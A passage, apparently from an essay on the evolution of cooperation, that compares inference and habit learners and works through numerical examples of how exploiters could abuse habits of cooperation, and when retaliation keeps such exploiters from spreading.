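They also tried learners that were either more or less generous than the partner they had inferred. The less generous learners resisted a wider range of strategies when the benefit of cooperating was small, but lost this advantage when the benefit was large. Partners easily exploited the more generous learners when the benefit was small and the future counted for little. When the benefit was large and the future counted for a lot, the more generous learners did well against partners who rewarded cooperation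 and punished defection.

Inference protects the learner here because the learner copies its partner, and so becomes selfish when the partner is selfish. The observer in the inference view lacks this protection because they adopt the goal of pleasing others from the people they watch, then apply it to somebody else. Patra and colleagues also imposed no penalty on the learners for making inferences, and their reactive opponents couldn't adapt. A partner who knew how the learner worked could cooperate until the learner was confident, and then defect.

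### Exploiting a habit

Seymour and his colleagues concede that a clever enough agent could work out that other people are habit learners, encourage habits of cooperation in them, and exploit those habits later. For example, a manager might spend a year building a culture in which staff cover for each other, and then cut several posts, expecting the remaining staff to do the work. Simon's limit on c wouldn't protect the staff, because selection would enforce it only over many generations.

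With the payoffs used so far, an exploiter who cooperates with somebody for 300 rounds raises the victim's stored value for cooperating to about 28.5, compared with 14 for defecting. If the exploiter then defects in every round and the victim's only cue is who the partner is, each betrayal lowers the value of cooperating by just 1%, because most of that value comes from the later rounds the victim still expects. The victim therefore cooperates through 71 betrayals before trying defection.

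Even this very slow learner is better off than someone who never trusted the partner. Over the first 300 rounds, the learner earned 600 points more than mutual defection would have yielded, and then lost 71. The exploiter gained 2 points from each betrayal, or 142 in total, but will lose 2 points in every later round if both players defect. The exploiter therefore comes out ahead only if the relationship would have ended within 142 rounds of the first betrayal.

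Most people would react sooner. If the cue includes the partner's last move, as it did for the Q-learners that remembered one round, a betrayal immediately changes the cue, and the victim acts on the values stored for the new one. The rule Daw and colleagues proposed should also return control to the planner once the habit's predictions become unreliable. But adapting quickly does not protect a learner completely. Weis and colleagues' agents were open to extortion because they adapted.

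A habit of cooperating with one particular partner is hard for that partner to exploit, because they have to build it by cooperating, and a victim who unlearns it still trusts everyone else. If the habit is instead cued by the type of game, any stranger can exploit cooperation that other people have rewarded, and a victim who unlearns it becomes less cooperative with everyone in that type of game. The theory depends on this second kind of habit to explain cooperation in one-shot anonymous encounters.

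Relearning also does more harm with this kind of habit, mostly because people stop cooperating with honest partners. Suppose someone whose stored value for cooperating is 30 meets eight exploiters in a row in one-shot games. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls below 14 and they start defecting against everyone. They lose only 8 points to the exploiters, since defecting would have earned 1 each time instead of 0. But they lose 16 the next time they defect against an honest partner in a repeated encounter.

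Whether exploiters spread depends on how other people respond. In a repeated encounter, an exploiter earns 14 from a partner who stops cooperating after the first betrayal, but 50 from one who keeps cooperating out of habit for all ten rounds. If s is the share of partners who keep cooperating, exploiters average 14 + 36s. They would earn 30 by cooperating, so exploitation earns more only if s is above four ninths. A minority of these slow learners can therefore rely on others' retaliation to keep exploiters from spreading. If slow learners became much more common, exploiters would multiply and selection would favour people who reacted faster, although they could still be generous when first meeting a stranger.
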